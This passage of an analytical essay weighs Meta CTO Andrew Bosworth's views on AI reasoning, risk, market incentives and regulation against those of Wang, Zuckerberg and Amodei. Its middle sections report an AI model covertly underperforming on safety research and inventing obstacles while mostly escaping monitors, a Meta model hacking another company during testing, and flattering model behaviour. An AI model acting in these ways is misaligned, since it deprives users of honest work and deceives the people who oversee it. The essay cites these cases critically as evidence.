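The sharpest disagreement comes from Wang, who trains Meta's models. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg reports that Wang expected models to be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Wang saw the remaining obstacles as specialist know-how, infrastructure and experimentation, and "no longer intelligence". He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nobody constrained it.

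He used the word "superintelligence" in its usual sense. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him on systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also denied that this outcome was inevitable and criticised people in the industry who assume it is.

Wang and Bosworth make different forecasts, but both think that raw intelligence no longer limits AI in much of its work, and that the difficulty is connecting it to the world. Bosworth sees this as slow human work, because designers have to make a product that people will use. Wang is thinking mainly of AI research, where the models might soon do the connecting and experimenting themselves. If they can, progress could accelerate even if consumers don't change their habits, and Bosworth's experience of how slowly people adopt products would be a poor guide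 to its pace.

Wang sees the training of Meta's best models first-hand, so his judgement on this point carries weight. But he also leads a laboratory that aims to build superintelligence, which gives him an incentive to believe it is possible. Bosworth has the opposite incentive, and he spoke two months earlier, before the result that prompted Wang's post.

### What the proofs of 2026 refute

Wang was responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude and announced it in November. Giella reports that Alpöge said he guided the model through the proof until "Claude began to leave me in awe".

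Two months earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

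These results refute the description of current AI as an "associative database". A database can return only what someone has put into it, and no proof of either result existed to put in. Finding a proof requires building long chains of steps, each following from those before, and abandoning the chains that fail. That is reasoning by any ordinary standard, and organising thousands of attempts over several days involves planning.

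Bosworth could reply that he was describing the models of 2023, and that the systems of 2026 add a great deal to them: training in step-by-step reasoning, software that runs many agents together, and programs that check proofs. This defends his description of the earlier models better than his prediction that language models were not on a path to reasoning. Within three years, developers had achieved reasoning by building on language models. He had effectively conceded this by July, when he listed reasoning among the technologies where Meta had fallen behind.

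The proofs are weaker evidence about diminishing returns, because they came from new methods as well as more computing, and nobody can tell from them how much each contributed. They also have no bearing on LeCun's point about the physical world.

They also do not show that AGI has arrived. Mathematics is only one part of intellectual work, and it is unusual because a computer can check a formal proof exactly, so a system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. No program can check a legal strategy or a plan for a school in that way. AI could be superhuman at mathematics and unreliable at office work, which is compatible with Bosworth's view that AGI remains some way off. He expressed that view sixteen days after OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, so he was not simply unaware of what the models could do.

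His forecast deserves less weight than it did. In 2023 he thought language models were not heading towards reasoning. That was the part of his view that events could test within three years, and it was wrong because he underestimated the models. His claim about ordinary tasks has held up better, since tasks such as booking a race or making toast rarely require a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

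## How he weighs risk and regulation against competition

Bosworth thought little of language models in 2023, so he also doubted that they were dangerous, and he questioned why people in the industry said they were. He reminded Semafor of a remark that the mathematician John von Neumann supposedly made about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Sometimes someone confesses a sin in order to take credit for it." He thought there was a lot of that in Silicon Valley, though he allowed that people might sincerely believe what they said.

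The comparison is awkward for him because von Neumann was mocking Oppenheimer's vanity, and the bomb was as destructive as Oppenheimer said. A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't affect whether it is true. The theory also fits some people badly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), which would be an unlikely way to take credit for their work.

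### A chance above zero

On the September 2026 podcast, Bosworth was more careful. 张 reports him saying that he couldn't put the chance of AI causing human extinction at zero, but didn't see it happening himself. He added that he works with the technology, understands its mechanisms well and feels comfortable with it. According to the article's summary, he refuted the idea of extinction, which is stronger than anything the article reports him saying.

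Bosworth answered "not zero" but gave no figure, which leaves a very wide range. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected loss among eight billion people is 8,000 lives, comparable to the risks that governments manage with ordinary safety rules. If it is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 80 million. His answer could fit with treating extinction as a remote possibility or as the most important problem in his field.

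Bosworth's familiarity with the technology is some reason to trust his judgment, but Alexandr Wang knows it at least as well and is much more worried. People who know how a model is built also can't always explain its behaviour. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that it couldn't find the exact cause of a serious fault in its own GPT-6 Astra model.

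### "If it isn't aligned, you won't use it"

Bosworth's main reason for confidence is commercial. On the same podcast he argued that people won't use a tool that isn't aligned, in his narrow sense of the word, and that every product in history has faced this powerful constraint. Zuckerberg made the same argument on X nine days earlier, writing that labs have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned".

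There is good evidence for this incentive. In 2022 OpenAI trained a small version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Alignment in Bosworth's sense mattered more to users than a huge increase in size, and the same kind of training helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted. Customers can also switch easily. A programmer whose coding agent deletes the wrong files can move to a competitor's within minutes.

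But customers can only punish a fault they notice. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making models more capable. A customer who saw only the weaker work would probably conclude that the task was hard. Someone would first have to suspect that the framing mattered, and then grade roughly 490 independent items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level.

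The finding concerns a narrow kind of work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its automated monitors mostly missed the problem, but its staff found it by looking for it, not because customers left. A company might look that hard because it expects customers to care eventually, but the market doesn't ensure that it will look.

Users may also like the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It had released the update partly because people who tried it in tests seemed to like it. Bosworth appears to see this danger, since he praised the Muse agent for volunteering the opposing view after it gives advice, which he said he hadn't seen in other mainstream models. Meta will have a commercial reason to keep this behavior if people value being contradicted, and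 to tone it down if they prefer agreement.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

The market argument is even weaker when someone other than the user suffers the harm. In August 2026, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported such a case at Bosworth's own company, and Meta confirmed it. The hacked company had not chosen to use the model, so it could not punish Meta by no longer using it. Because the break-in happened during a test, Meta could have caused this harm even if its product did everything customers asked.

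Unlike Bosworth, Zuckerberg has an answer to this. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. A company that suffers a break-in can sue the developer even if it was never a customer. This gives developers a financial reason to protect outsiders. But the victim has to find out whose model was responsible and prove its losses, which may be hard when an agent has passed through several other systems first. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest harms.

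Consumer pressure also takes time, as Bosworth's own example shows. He said on the September podcast that critics had attacked Microsoft over security in the late 1990s, but within ten years it had become a model for the industry. Trust takes longer to win than to lose, he said, and a company rebuilds it by consistently meeting people's expectations. Microsoft did improve a great deal, but in the meantime the Code Red worm of 2001 spread to hundreds of thousands of servers running its software and used them to attack the White House website. Many of the servers' owners didn't know they had a problem, and the White House was a victim whether or not it used the software. Most of Microsoft's customers stayed because they had few practical alternatives.

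Everyone could recover from Code Red by patching and restarting their machines, but the warnings about advanced AI concern failures from which recovery might be impossible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. If he is right, cancelling a subscription afterward would achieve nothing. Bosworth's argument works well for the faults that ordinary products have, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will have only those.

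### Why Meta delayed Muse

Meta can cite the Muse agent as a product it delayed because it thought the agent wasn't ready. Bosworth said the company wanted to make the agent's design more private, and Zuckerberg said the delay lasted several months and was for safety and security. For the private mode, the company worked with Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging service Signal. Meta promised to publish a technical paper that independent researchers could check, and to pay people who find flaws.

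These steps are expensive, and the promise of outside checks makes them more persuasive than an assurance from Meta alone. Meta had particular reason to be careful because a privacy failure had forced it to suspend its employee-tracking programme in June.

The delay is also to be expected if the market argument is right. Muse handles its users' messages and purchases, so a leak would hurt the people who decide whether to keep using it, and they would hear about it. The delay is therefore good evidence that Meta protects its users when their trust is at stake, but much weaker evidence that it would take the same care over harms to outsiders or faults that nobody would trace back to it.

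### Treating AI as a person

Muse also has what Bosworth called a little character, which gives visual feedback as the agent works. He said it helps people who aren't early adopters understand whether the AI is doing anything and how to deal with it. Yet on the same podcast he warned against attributing feelings or consciousness to AI, a view that has been described as close to Yann LeCun's. Bosworth doesn't think today's systems are conscious, and he thinks treating them as though they were could make alignment harder.

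The article doesn't explain how. One plausible explanation is that people who believe an assistant has feelings may hesitate to correct it or switch it off, or may trust it as they would a friend. That would be a good reason to design assistants carefully, but it has no bearing on whether an AI could be conscious.

The little character doesn't contradict this warning, because a cartoon can show that a program is busy without suggesting that it suffers. Companions are harder to reconcile with the warning. In July, according to the transcript in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, he expected some people to want an AI with a personality and a face, and others to want twenty agents for different parts of their lives. He wanted a single reliable one and was content for it to be "an amorphous entity". He tried not to judge other people's choices and thought the market would provide the whole range. He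 also predicted that AI would give most people more time for human contact. But if treating AI as a person makes alignment harder, companies that compete to sell the most lifelike companion will make the problem worse while satisfying their customers.

### Moving fast without losing the public

Bosworth discussed the pace of AI development in March 2025 on Possible, a podcast hosted by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger. According to the summary in eMarketer's *Meta CTO says Google, Amazon could fall behind in AI race*, he thinks companies that want to dominate AI need to "move fast and break things" instead of slowing down to evaluate risks or respond to competitors. He also thought that large cloud companies such as Google might be slowed by their existing businesses, while Meta had stayed nimble.

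The summary doesn't quote him, and "move fast and break things" is an old Facebook motto, so the phrase may be eMarketer's. The notes to the episode, Possible's *Andrew Bosworth on AI, wearables, and mixed reality* (2025), list a nearly five-minute discussion of ensuring that AI is used for good, in which he may have qualified his remarks. The summary is fair evidence that he favoured speed, but not that he thought companies should ignore risk.

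A month later, in his interview with Andreessen Horowitz, he gave a reason for caution, saying that entire technologies can be derailed "if people overstep socially". His example was nuclear power, which he thought had lost decades for reasons that "weren't that strong". He blamed the industry: "They just played it wrong. They ignored the public."

He was talking about smart glasses and privacy rather than catastrophe, but the example has wider implications. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, along with high construction costs, did much to turn people against nuclear power. This also hurt companies that had never had an accident. If AI is similar, a developer's own good conduct can't fully protect it, so each developer has a stake in how safely its competitors work.

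### Faces, consent and unclear laws

Bosworth's most specific complaint about regulation concerns face recognition. He told Semafor in 2023 that he would like glasses that could help wearers recognise people they had already met. Some people have prosopagnosia, which leaves them unable to recognise faces, and nearly everyone sometimes forgets a name. He imagined asking a new acquaintance for permission, then telling the glasses to remember that person's face.

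Even with that permission, he said, he couldn't offer the feature in Illinois or Texas. To recognize an acquaintance, the glasses must measure the face of everyone who approaches, including strangers, and compare the measurements with the stored ones. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects these measurements, and it lets people sue. The Texas law also requires consent, though only the state's attorney general can enforce it. "I think these are bad laws," Bosworth said, because they prevent something "completely sensible".

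He has a reasonable case. Glasses could delete a stranger's measurements within a fraction of a second without telling the wearer anything, and it is hard to see who that would harm. A law could allow brief matching and still forbid companies from keeping the scan or identifying people without their consent.

Meta's history explains why legislators might not rely on its restraint. The company paid $650 million to settle claims under the Illinois law over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Bosworth told Semafor that he didn't think anyone was building glasses to identify random people. Less than a year later, two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face-search service and used them to find strangers' names and addresses. Meta hadn't built that feature, but that didn't make bystanders any safer. The gap is the same as in the market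 argument, because the buyer benefits from the glasses but the data comes from other people's faces.

By April 2025, Bosworth was treating the matter more as an open question. He said that with a better memory he would know the other person's name, and asked whether he was allowed to use a tool to supplement his memory. "Because it's your face," he added, and asked where the line should be.

His wider complaint in 2023 was regulatory uncertainty. He said Meta had grown up in a period of "incredible regulatory stability", but states were now passing arbitrary laws, such as those in Texas and Florida on content moderation. In Europe, he said, it was sometimes unclear how a company could appeal a decision. "More often than not, it's not limitations," he said. "It's open questions." He had a point about the moderation laws, since the US Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024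 without deciding whether the laws were constitutional.

Bosworth objects to some clear laws, such as those on face recognition, as well as to legal uncertainty, so he wouldn't necessarily welcome a strict law just because it was clear. His complaint about uncertainty also weakens Zuckerberg's appeal to liability, because a company can't accurately weigh the cost of harming someone if the courts haven't settled what it would owe.

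### The call for a slowdown

The dispute over regulation sharpened in September 2026, when Amodei proposed a three-step safety plan that included a slowdown coordinated between companies and countries, but not a complete halt. ABC News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the idea. At a conference on 15 September, Amodei compared AI with the car industry and said that when one company has a safety incident, the others should examine their own records instead of attacking it. He added that even if AI stopped improving, businesses were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value it could already offer. Waiting would therefore mean giving up less than it seems.

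The case for coordination holds even if every company is careful. In an invented example, three more months of testing would save a lab $5 billion in expected accident costs but lose it $2 billion in delayed sales. If a rival releases its model in the meantime, the lab loses another $10 billion as customers leave. Waiting alone therefore makes the lab $7 billion worse off, but if both wait, each is $3 billion better off. Neither will test for longer without an assurance that the other will too.

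The same day, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and can act on its own. Meta had delayed Muse, he said, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". In the example, this amounts to denying that a lab would lose anything like $10 billion by waiting alone. Muse's release is evidence for this, since it still attracted millions of downloads after a delay of several months.

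He also proposed a different safeguard, that labs devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards AI that improves itself. This would reduce the danger that worries Amodei most without requiring rivals or governments to agree. But outsiders can't easily check how Meta uses its computers, and even a minority of its computing power would be large. A quarter of its planned capital spending for 2026, for example, is more than $32 billion.

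Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, took a similar position at the conference. He said companies should pause if they find that their product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. That rule works when a company can recognise an unsafe product before releasing it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in speed, because it sells the chips that labs buy to go faster, just as Anthropic might benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead over Meta.

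The strongest reason to oppose a slowdown is that some competitors might not join it, a point Zuckerberg made about government reviews. After the Trump administration ordered a voluntary 30-day review of new models, he told an interviewer in July that 30 or 60 days was "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field (Quartz, 2026). According to the news site Nukta, he argued in an August essay that even a one-month delay could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models advanced. In most cases, he preferred close collaboration between labs and the government to a rigid review.

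That is in tension with his account of Muse. If Meta could delay an important product for several months and still succeed, it seems able to accept a month's review. Zuckerberg could reply that Muse is a consumer app, whereas if an open model is delayed, developers will build on a Chinese one and might stay with it. If so, the Muse delay doesn't show that labs will wait when the race is close, which is the situation Amodei's proposal is meant to address.

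Bosworth has made no known statement on the slowdown or on laws specifically for the most advanced models. He may well agree with Zuckerberg, since he repeated the market argument soon after Zuckerberg had used it against Amodei, and his 2025 remarks on speed also suggest agreement. But he could believe that customers punish bad products and still want governments to test the dangerous ones. His nuclear example gives him a commercial reason to want such testing, because a serious accident at another company could turn the public against Meta's AI too.
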